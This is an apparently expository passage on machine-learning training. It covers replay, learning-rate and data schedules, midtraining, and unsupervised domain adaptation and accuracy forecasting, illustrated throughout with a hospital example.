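For instance, if the reference method needs 10 million tokens to match ordinary fine-tuning and 18.7 million to match fine-tuning with replay, the gain is 1.87. Kotha and Liang take this to mean that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data to match fine-tuning with replay. That is only approximately true, because ordinary fine-tuning might benefit more or less from extra data than the reference method does.

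They also tested replay in midtraining, where the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell over the last 10%. It did not restart when the target data was introduced.

| Target | Gain from replay in fine-tuning | Gain from replay in midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 |

These figures come from the main text. The caption of the opening figure instead gives 1.87 and 2.06 for FineMath, which appears to be a mistake. Kotha and Liang also report that, on a logarithmic scale, replay in midtraining achieved 67.4% of their largest gain for FineMath and 46.0% for Flan. Those largest gains, 2.49 and 4.80, came from schedules that also moved some target data earlier. The percentages match the figures in the main text, since $\ln1.85/\ln2.49$ is 0.674 and $\ln2.06/\ln4.80$ is 0.46.

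Replay also helped when Kotha and Liang fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. One model learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and adding general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. General instruction data helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation task. Another model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and adding generic text improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. In these tests, replay was added to the target data instead of replacing earlier training, so it took extra compute. If half of the fine-tuning data are replay, fine-tuning takes twice as many steps.

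### Why might replay help?

Kotha and Liang suggest two explanations. One is that the sudden change of data destabilises the model. The training loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the change or give the model more steps to recover. But higher learning rates made the jump larger and still led to a lower final loss, so the jump may not do much lasting harm. The gains were also larger in midtraining, where the learning rate did not restart, which suggests the restart isn't the main problem.

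The other explanation is overfitting, which Kotha and Liang illustrate with a linear model that has 400 parameters. Pretraining brings the parameters close to the right values for the target. If the model is then trained on fewer than 400 noisy target examples, it can fit them all exactly, including the noise, and may end up worse than before. Adding pretraining examples limits how far the noise can move the parameters. As with the blood marker, the source data add some bias but remove more variance.

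This fits the evidence that models tolerate more repetition in mixtures. However, in the linear model, a well-chosen penalty on large parameter changes worked better than replay. Weight decay, the closest equivalent in the language models, helped little in midtraining and improved accuracy by less than 2% in the web-navigation task. Overfitting is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but replay seems to do something that standard regularisation does not.

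### When replay stops helping

Replay helps most when the model was trained on little target data before fine-tuning. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the StarCoder data into the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes raised the loss. Too much replay can also hurt, and the harm began at a lower amount for StarCoder than for the other two targets, possibly because the generic text contained almost no code. In the Basque experiments, the improvement in loss shrank as the amount of Basque text grew, although accuracy still improved.

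The benefit was fairly constant from 150 million to 1.9 billion parameters when all the target data came at the end of training, and the tests at 8 billion parameters suggest that it persists in larger models.

Frontier training runs are much larger. Kotha and Liang put typical pretraining at around 10 trillion tokens, about 150 times the longest run by Sedova and colleagues. They put typical specialised collections at around 10 billion tokens. Fifteen passes over such a collection would make up only 1.5% of the run, leaving plenty of generic text to limit memorisation. But the best repetition count fell with model size in some experiments and rose in others, so nobody can yet confidently predict the best count at that scale.

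## When during training should the target data appear?

Suppose hospital B trains its own language model from scratch and wants it to write discharge letters. It could save its letters for the end and fine-tune on them alone. It could add a midtraining stage, which mixes letters with web text after most of pretraining. Or it could mix a small share of letters into the web text from the first step. The same letters can have quite different effects under these three schedules, partly because models forget and partly because developers change the learning rate during training.

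### How the learning rate weights each example

At step $t$, gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta_t g_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch. A batch is a small sample, so its gradient is partly noise. Developers usually raise the learning rate to a peak early in training, then lower it later because smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over almost the whole run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it at the peak and lowers it only near the end.

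Many developers save their best data for this final decay because the loss falls quickly then and little training follows that could overwrite what the model learns. But *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learning rate also acts as a weight on each example. At a hundredth of the peak rate, the same gradient moves the parameters only a hundredth as far. Saving data for the end therefore gives the model less time to forget it, but also reduces how much each example changes the model.

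Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the two effects. The usual optimiser for language models, AdamW, shrinks the parameters by a factor of $1-\eta_t\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. After $T$ steps, the update from step $i$ has a weight of

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

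in the final parameters. With a constant learning rate, the last step counts most. If the rate instead falls in a straight line from $\eta$ to zero, the weight is roughly proportional to $u\,e^{-u^2/(2\tau)}$, where $u$ is the fraction of training still to come and $\tau=1/(\eta\lambda T)$. This is largest at $u=\sqrt\tau$. With $\tau=0.04$, the most influential updates come when 20% of training remains, and the very last ones count for almost nothing. Bergsma and colleagues add a correction for early updates, which become outdated as the rest of the model changes, so the best position is somewhat later than this formula gives.

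They tested the idea on models with 610 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. Five billion of those tokens came from a code-rich mixture, placed in a different tenth of the run for each model. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was before the drop, even though the training loss kept falling after the drop. In a larger model, whose learning rate fell steadily to zero during continued pretraining, the best data worked better in the middle of that stage than at the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also reports that models trained with a steady decay to zero had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end of training.

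### The best order depends on the learning rate

Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from the lowest quality to the highest. With a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss than a random order. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the average benchmark score was 50.3 for sorted text and 50.6 for randomly ordered text. Averaging the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model reduces noise without shrinking the steps. With this averaging and a constant rate, the score was 51.0 for sorted text and 49.9 for randomly ordered text. Lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak also restored some of the benefit of sorting.

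*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the same idea with specialised target data. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued training on another 21 billion tokens, 10% to 48% of them mathematics. They kept the amount of mathematics fixed, repeated none of it, and varied when it appeared. When the learning rate fell throughout the continued training, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave the lowest loss on mathematics. When the rate stayed constant, the ranking reversed, and a final stage of pure mathematics was best. They found the same reversal in a 3-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

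A calculation helps explain the reversal. Suppose the target data make up 10% of the tokens in a run. The table shows the total learning rate applied to them, scaled so that a whole run on target data alone at the peak rate would total 1. In the second column of totals, the rate falls linearly to zero over the whole run, and in the third it does so over the last 4%.

| When the target data appear | Constant rate | Decay over the whole run | Decay over the last 4% |
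|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% of the run, target share 100% | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.080 |
| Last 20% of the run, target share 50% | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Whole run, target share 10% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.098 |

With a constant learning rate, every schedule gives the same total, so the developer may as well put the target data last, where the model has the least time to forget them. If the rate decays over the whole run, saving the target data for the end loses 95% of the total. Starting the decay after the target data have been in use for a while preserves most of the total and still reduces the noise at the end.

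The experiments support this compromise. In all 19 comparisons, the best schedule kept the learning rate at its peak when the mathematics or code first appeared and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained them. A proof in a simplified model also shows that saving all the target data for a final stage is optimal under a constant learning rate but not under a sufficiently strong linear decay. With further assumptions, the best plan under decay is to start with generic data, then mix in a rising share of target data, and finish with target data alone.

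The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same interaction, with four runs. Two of them raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training. This gave the best score, 38.1, with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule.

Developers can also change the batch size, because a larger batch averages out noise much as a lower learning rate does. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce the batch size when better data arrive, which gives more steps for the same number of tokens, and increase it again near the end. In a 15-billion-parameter model midtrained on 108 billion tokens, average accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 3.0 points higher than with a cosine schedule. They model better data as the same task with less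 noise in the answers, so their theory doesn't directly cover a change of subject.

### Midtraining as a bridge

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) argue that midtraining works by giving fine-tuning a better starting point. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly from C4, a collection of web text. Partway through, they began mixing in one of five kinds of specialised data. They then fine-tuned each model on small datasets, including 5,000 examples of Python code and 7,500 school mathematics problems.

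The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning. The token counts follow from the starting points and shares.

| Midtraining mix | Start (billions of tokens) | Specialised tokens (billions) | Loss on Python | Loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | – | – | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% code | 13 | 23 | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| 12% mathematics | 42 | 10 | 2.175 | 0.851 |
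| 5% instructions | 84 | 2 | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% general knowledge | 84 | 9 | 2.174 | 0.943 |
| 20% filtered web text | 84 | 9 | 2.175 | 0.943 |

The code and mathematics mixes each helped in their own domain, while mismatched mixes had almost no effect. The comparison is not entirely fair to the instruction mix, which started much later than the code mix and supplied about a tenth as many specialised tokens. But the mathematics mix supplied 10 billion tokens and still didn't improve the loss on Python, so quantity alone cannot explain the pattern.

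To predict which mixes will help, Liu and colleagues measure how similar two collections of text are from how often each token appears in them. The score is

$$\text{prox}=0.4\,(\text{cosine})+0.3\,(\text{Jaccard})+0.3\,(\text{Jensen–Shannon}).$$

The cosine term compares the directions of the two lists of token frequencies, the Jaccard term is the proportion of distinct tokens that both collections contain, and the last term measures how similar the two probability distributions are. The proximity advantage of a mix $M$ for a target $T$ is

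$$\text{PA}(M\to T)=\text{prox}(M,T)-\text{prox}(\text{C4},T),$$

so it is positive if the mix resembles the target more than C4 does. Its correlation with the improvement after fine-tuning was 0.87 in the smallest model and weaker in larger ones. The measure ignores word order, so two collections could use the same words and have little else in common. Even so, it takes almost no compute, which makes it a reasonable first filter for candidate mixes.

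Liu and colleagues also give a reason why midtraining might reduce forgetting. Let $L_G$ be the loss on generic data and $L_T$ the loss on the target, and suppose the curvature of $L_G$ is at most $M_G$. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ then changes $L_G$ by at most

$$-\eta\langle\nabla L_G,\nabla L_T\rangle+\tfrac12M_G\eta^2\|\nabla L_T\|^2.$$

If $\eta$ is small enough, the same step lowers $L_T$ by at least $\tfrac12\eta\|\nabla L_T\|^2$. Adding up $K$ steps from the starting parameters $\theta_0$ gives

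$$\Delta L_G\le-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle\nabla L_G(\theta_k),\nabla L_T(\theta_k)\rangle+M_G\,\eta\,\big(L_T(\theta_0)-L_T^*\big),$$

where $L_T^*$ is the lowest possible target loss. The first term raises the bound when the two gradients conflict. The second depends on how much the model still has to learn about the target, which midtraining reduces. This is only an upper limit, though, and midtraining could also change the first term for better or worse.

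The measured effect on forgetting varied a lot across model sizes and data mixes. After fine-tuning on Python, the code mix lowered the loss on C4 from 5.03 to 4.61 in a 410-million-parameter model, but only from 3.075 to 3.070 in the largest model. The mathematics mix had a larger effect in the largest model, where it lowered the C4 loss from 3.13 to 3.02 after fine-tuning on mathematics.

### Start time and target share

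Liu and colleagues compared midtraining with continued pretraining, which switches the model entirely to specialised data. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss on Python was 2.31 with neither method, 2.22 after a switch to pure code at 83 billion tokens, and 2.13 when code made up 20% of the data from 13 billion tokens onwards. The run that switched to pure code used about twice as much code, but the cosine schedule had lowered its learning rate to about a third of the peak by the time of the switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing.

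For their two smallest models, they also varied the starting point and the share of code. With an early start, the highest share they tried, 80%, gave the lowest loss on Python, but with a start at 105 billion tokens, 80% did substantially worse than 10%. Results also got worse as the start moved from 42 to 63 to 84 billion tokens, even though the share of code rose from 10% to 20% to 30%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models become less able to adapt (lose plasticity) as pretraining goes on. The learning rate may be a simpler explanation for part of this. In those last three runs, the amount of code rose from about 9 to 13 billion tokens, but if each token is weighted in proportion to the learning rate at the time, the amounts are about 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5 billion. A low rate doesn't obviously explain why 80% code did worse than 10% at 105 billion tokens, since the larger share still supplied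 eight times as much code. One possibility, which *Index SLM* raises for its own cosine runs, is that a model needs to adjust after a sudden change of data and can't adjust enough when the learning rate is low.

### Repeating the fine-tuning set throughout pretraining

In its experiments with repeated text, DatologyAI mixed the fine-tuning data into pretraining from the start, which it calls specialised pretraining. Each fine-tuning set contained 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. After pretraining, the company fine-tuned each model on the same set until the loss on held-out text stopped falling. It fine-tuned the comparison models the same way but left the specialised set out of their pretraining.

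| Target text | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On proofs, the specialised model with 1 billion parameters beat a conventionally pretrained and fine-tuned model with 3 billion. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by up to 6 percentage points, even though the reductions in loss look small. On music, replay during fine-tuning improved the conventional model, but it still did worse than the specialised model without replay.

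The gains were larger for targets unlike the pretraining data. In a separate test on translation from English to Japanese, early exposure to translated text lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the other pretraining text, and by about 5% when that text contained almost no Japanese. Similarity measures were less useful for comparing different subjects. A classifier's ability to tell the target from the pretraining text had a correlation with the gain of 0.90 in the Japanese test, but −0.98 across music, chemistry and proofs. Three subjects are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result is a reason not to rely on one measure of similarity.

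Very small sets worked better when they were added later. With 30 million tokens of music, adding the set at a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens gave better results after fine-tuning than including it from the start. DatologyAI attributes the worse results of early exposure to too much repetition. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one early schedule used a 0.1% share for 200 billion tokens, so it made about seven passes over the set, the same as the late schedule. With only 3 million tokens, the late schedule made about 67 passes, and the model still overfitted badly.

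DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that specialised data belong in pretraining. Its results for small datasets also don't fully support its advice to include such data as early as possible.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found the largest gains on text unlike ordinary web pages. Their schedules were also more similar than their names suggest, because the code mix that Liu and colleagues describe as midtraining began only 10% of the way through pretraining. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for early exposure than for a short stage at the end.

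The amount of target data explains much of the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and DatologyAI about target shares. Liu and colleagues had nearly 200 billion tokens of code and never had to repeat any, so an early share of 80% was practical. DatologyAI had 300 million tokens of music. A 10% share worked best in runs of less than 30 billion tokens, but at that share the model began to overfit between 50 and 70 billion tokens, after roughly 20 passes over the music.

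The learning rate may explain why starting late worked better for DatologyAI than for Liu and colleagues. DatologyAI used a cosine schedule designed for 2 trillion tokens but stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still about 98% of its peak. The music data it mixed in late could therefore still change the model substantially, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on their late code mixes at a much lower rate.

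Neither study fully separates timing from the amount of exposure. Liu and colleagues' models saw more code at any given share when they started on it earlier, and DatologyAI added early exposure on top of the usual fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained models with 135 million parameters for exactly one pass over a set of music data and varied how much of it appeared during pretraining. Saving all of it for a separate final stage gave the lowest loss on music immediately after that stage. But when they fine-tuned the models on chemistry, those that had seen some of the music data earlier forgot less of it.

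Feng and colleagues also continued the music stage until the loss stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to the immediate loss, but it still reduced later forgetting. DatologyAI's gains in immediate loss may have depended on many passes during pretraining, since Feng and colleagues allowed at most one.

They explain the lasting benefit with a two-layer linear network. Suppose a feature useful only for music has strength $ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters in the two layers. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so if pretraining leaves both at zero, fine-tuning can't change either. The model must then learn music by altering features it also uses for other text, and later training on chemistry can overwrite those changes. Early exposure to music creates a separate feature that training on chemistry doesn't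 affect. Parameters in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so the separation would be less complete.

Early exposure therefore matters more if Hospital B expects to fine-tune its model again, for example to write referral letters. If it needs only discharge letters, a well-designed final stage may be enough.

### Changing pretraining or using an existing model

Adding a small specialised set to a pretraining run that is already planned takes little extra compute, because the set replaces some of the generic text. DatologyAI found that specialised shares of up to 5% hardly affected the loss on generic data, but a 10% share did affect it. However, the developer must have the target data before the run starts, and testing another share means repeating some or all of the pretraining.

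For most hospitals, the alternative is to download a model. DatologyAI estimates that training a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one after about 1 trillion tokens of use, because the smaller model takes less compute to run. A hospital that wrote 50,000 discharge letters a year, using 10,000 tokens for each letter and the patient's notes, would need 2,000 years to reach that point. A company with millions of users could reach it much sooner.

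Even that estimate may favour specialised pretraining, because the 3-billion-parameter model in the comparison was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens. The public versions of OLMo-1B that Springer and colleagues tested were pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, 15 times as many. DatologyAI's largest saving was a factor of 1.75, so a freely available model with far more pretraining could easily be the better choice, unless long pretraining had made it hard to fine-tune.

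Developers who start from an existing model can still choose when to add the target data. Kotha and Liang argue that, for some tasks, the target data need not appear in pretraining if the later adaptation is done well. In *PRISM* (2026), adding mathematics, code and science data to a 3-billion-parameter model worked best after the developers had finished pretraining and extended the length of text it could handle. This is weak evidence for waiting, because the later versions may have been better models to start with, but it suggests that a finished model can still benefit from midtraining.

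If the developer of the existing model has released a version from before the learning rate fell, hospital B could start there. Yano and colleagues found that models pretrained without learning rate decay did better after fine-tuning. B could then train on a mix of its letters and generic text at a high learning rate, and lower the rate only towards the end. If only the final version is available, B would have to raise the learning rate again, which could increase forgetting. B should therefore use held-out letters to compare this approach with ordinary fine-tuning before paying for a new pretraining run.

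## What can unlabelled target data do?

Suppose hospital B has no diagnoses to share yet but can supply thousands of X-rays. Besides estimating importance weights or class proportions from them, a developer can use them to influence what the model learns or to predict how accurate it will be at B. Both uses depend on assumptions about B's diagnoses that the images alone cannot confirm.

### Learning features that look alike at both hospitals

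Of the three terms in the bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, a developer without B's diagnoses can reduce the source error and the divergence, but cannot measure the joint error. Domain-adversarial training does this with three networks. A feature extractor $g$ turns each image into a list of numbers, a classifier $h$ predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, and a discriminator $d$ uses the same numbers to guess which hospital the image came from. They train together on

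$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{d}\ \big[\hat R_S(h\circ g)-\mu\,L(d\circ g)\big],$$

where $L$ is the discriminator's average loss and $\mu$ sets how much the matching counts. The discriminator's updates lower $L$, while the feature extractor's updates raise it by removing whatever gave the hospital away, such as the paleness of B's pictures. CORAL is a simpler method that has no discriminator and penalises differences between the means and covariances of the two sets of features.

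If the features of patients with pneumonia end up similar at hospitals A and B, a classifier trained at A will work at B. But the discriminator is trained only to tell which hospital an image came from, so nothing in the training ensures that patients at B are matched with patients at A who have the same diagnosis.

### A perfect match that fails completely

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how badly this can fail. Suppose each X-ray yields a single number. At hospital A, the values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the patients above −0.5 have pneumonia. At hospital B, the values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the patients below 1.5 have pneumonia. The rule "pneumonia between −0.5 and 1.5" is right for every patient at both hospitals.

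Suppose the feature extractor now adds 1 to A's values and subtracts 1 from B's. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can do better than chance. But pneumonia cases now lie above 0.5 at A and below 0.5 at B. Any classifier's error rates at A and B therefore add up to 100%, so one that is right for every patient at A is wrong for every patient at B.

The bound still holds, because the joint error rose from 0 to 1 when the features changed, but the developer cannot see that rise. A different feature, $|x-0.5|$, would have matched the hospitals equally well and put pneumonia below 1 at both, so a classifier trained on it at A would also be right at B. Both features give zero source error and a perfect match, so the developer cannot tell from the available data which one to prefer.

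The two hospitals in this example have no inputs in common, but matching can also do harm when hospitals share inputs. If 10% of A's patients and 30% of B's have pneumonia, a classifier using perfectly matched features flags the same share of patients at both hospitals. That share can't equal both 10% and 30%, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on this sum that also covers imperfect matches, but for these proportions it gives only about 2.3 points.

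They also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of handwritten or photographed digits, each with different proportions of the ten digits. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires target labels. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case in which adversarial adaptation does worse than random guessing, even though ordinary training on the source data works on the target data.

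### Training on the model's own guesses

In self-training, a model trained at A labels B's images, and the developer then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were diagnoses. This can work when the patients form separate clusters and the first model labels most of each cluster correctly.

Suppose that at A the healthy patients' values cluster around −1 and those of patients with pneumonia around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the model's boundary is at 0. B has equal numbers of healthy patients and patients with pneumonia, but its scanner adds 0.8 to every value. A's model then misdiagnoses 25% of B's healthy patients. If the developer moves the boundary to the midpoint between the averages of the two pseudo-labelled groups, about 0.57, that share falls to 0.5%. If the scanner added 2.2 instead, practically all of B's patients would lie above 0. The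 model would then pseudo-label practically all of them as having pneumonia, and training on those labels would reinforce the error.

Most methods try to keep wrong guesses from accumulating. Some use only confident pseudo-labels, which leaves out the unfamiliar images on which the model most needs training. FixMatch takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student trains a teacher until it converges, uses it to label the images, trains a student on them, and repeats the process.

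### What the early comparisons found

These methods did well on standard tests such as adapting from photographs to sketches. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested them on eight datasets with more realistic shifts. The table covers three of these datasets, whose tasks are to find tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, classify land use in later satellite images (scored on the worst region), and predict the biological activity of molecules with new structures (scored by average precision). SwAV first learns from the unlabelled images by grouping altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tunes on the source labels.

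| Method | Tumours | Land use | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the source | 82.0% | 34.8% | 28.3% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% | 26.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 68.4% | 34.6% | 20.4% |
| Pseudo-labels, updated every batch | 67.7% | 33.7% | 19.7% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% | – |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% | – |

Of the eight datasets, only tumours and land use showed clear successes, and even on those most methods did worse than ordinary training. Much of the progress on tumours came from data augmentation, which needs no target data, since ordinary training without it scored 70.8%. The land-use images contained far more useful information than any method extracted. Training on extra satellite images with their true labels brought accuracy in the worst region to 58.7%.

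A year earlier, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion about the harder problem of having no target data. They used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative 67.2%, and no alternative beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point under any of their rules for choosing settings.

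### Choosing a method without target labels

The rule for choosing a method's settings made more difference than the choice of method. Every adaptation method has settings to tune, and without target labels they can't be tuned in the usual way, on a validation set from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

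One rule is to choose the settings that do best on held-out source data, which assumes that the target resembles the source. Another is to hold out one source hospital at a time and choose the settings that transfer best to it, which assumes that the target differs from the source hospitals about as much as they differ from each other. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy with the first rule, 63.8% with the second, and 68.9% when the settings were chosen using target labels. Most of the gap between the two rules came from one artificial dataset, in which the link between an image's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.

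The WILDS comparison tuned its methods on labelled data from a distribution other than the source and target. A developer with labels from a third hospital could do the same, but many have no such labels. Developers who skip adaptation face the same problem, because they still have to choose among unadapted models. Adapted models need ranking as well, because adaptation can make a model worse, as *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) points out.

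Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose a score for choosing the source data and the pretrained network before any adaptation. It uses the pretrained features to compute the average position of each source class, then measures the distance from each target image to the nearest class average, $d_1$, and to the next nearest, $d_2$. The score is the mean of

$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2}$$

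over the target images. An image at distance 0.3 from the pneumonia average and 0.5 from the healthy average contributes 0.4. On four image benchmarks, the score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation. It would be just as high, though, if B's images lay close to the wrong class average, so it depends on the pretrained features keeping each class together across hospitals.

### Do large pretrained models still need adaptation?

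Better pretrained models have reduced the gains from unlabelled data. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a very large collection of images, either on labelled source images alone or on those plus unlabelled images from the target, a set of German city scenes called Cityscapes. They scored each model by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones, averaged over the classes, with 100 as a perfect score.

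| Labelled source data | Source only | With unlabelled target images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Varied source data gave most of the gain that adaptation would otherwise have given. The adaptation method was also an elaborate form of self-training that kept the features close to the pretrained ones. Plain self-training raised the score for one synthetic dataset to only 73.6.

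The remaining benefit of adaptation seems to be protection against a poor choice of source data. Replacing one of the three synthetic datasets with another lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by only 0.7. Adding more unlabelled target images made almost no difference. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) does report a further gain of 2.4 points from scaling up the data, but this included adding labelled synthetic data, which probably explains most of the gain.

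Newer methods still improve on older ones. In *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) gained 1.3 and 1.4 points over strong adaptation methods by using two pretrained models together. Both gains came from tests with a single synthetic source, where adaptation has the most to correct.

### Training at test time

Developers can also use test-time training, which adapts the model to an unlabelled input when it arrives. *CoTBox-TTT* (2025) traces the idea to methods that give the network a side task needing no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Training briefly on the side task with the new image adjusts the features it shares with the main task. A later approach, entropy minimisation, makes the model's predictions on the new inputs more confident. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 60%, the update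 raises that probability, which helps only if the patient has pneumonia.

Adapting to new inputs can also cause some forgetting. *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement* (2025) adapted a noise-removal model to a new set of recordings, then retested it on an earlier test set. A standard speech-quality score fell from 3.13 to 3.07 in the worst case, but hardly changed when the model had adapted to one recording at a time.

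Some test-time training raises accuracy even when the source and target distributions are the same. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fitted a new last layer for each test image, using the 50 most similar labelled images in the training set. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 72.6% with no new data. The method resembles importance weighting with a single image as the target. They explain the gain in a similar way, arguing that a model too small to be accurate on all images can be accurate on those like the test image if it temporarily ignores the rest. The gains were smaller for larger models.

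Developers can use reinforcement learning to train language models on unlabelled questions. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards the answers that match it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote about two times in three with 16 samples and about five times in six with 64, because more samples make the vote less noisy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then makes the wrong answer more common, so that it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The most common answer is also wrong much more often on harder questions, where improvement would be most useful.

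*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on competition mathematics that was too hard for it. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong. The model's answers to each question became nearly unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero, so anyone watching only the level of agreement would have thought training was going well.

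### Forecasting target accuracy from source accuracy

If hospital B can't be sure that adaptation helps, it will at least want to know how accurate a model is likely to be. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models of many kinds and compared each one's source accuracy with its target accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line,

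$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected version of the test set, and 98.4% for 162 models of land use. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it.

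Suppose two older models scored 80% and 90% at A, and 60% and 75% at B. The line through them predicts that a new model scoring 95% at A will score about 85% at B. However, fitting the line required labels from B, and the line may not apply to every kind of model. On photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, for example, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

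The relation did not hold for the tumour images. Models that were all about 95% accurate at the source hospitals ranged from roughly 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Miller and colleagues also found weak relations for some artificial corruptions, such as random noise added to images.

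The relation can even reverse, as in the portable X-ray example. A model that relies on the mark in the corner is 5 points more accurate at A than one that uses the lungs, but 40 points less accurate at B. If models differ in how often they rely on the mark, each extra point of accuracy at A comes with a loss of eight points at B, so picking the most accurate model at A would mean picking the least accurate one at B.

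### Agreement between models

Without labels, the developer can still measure how often two models disagree on B's images. When they disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the images, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more.

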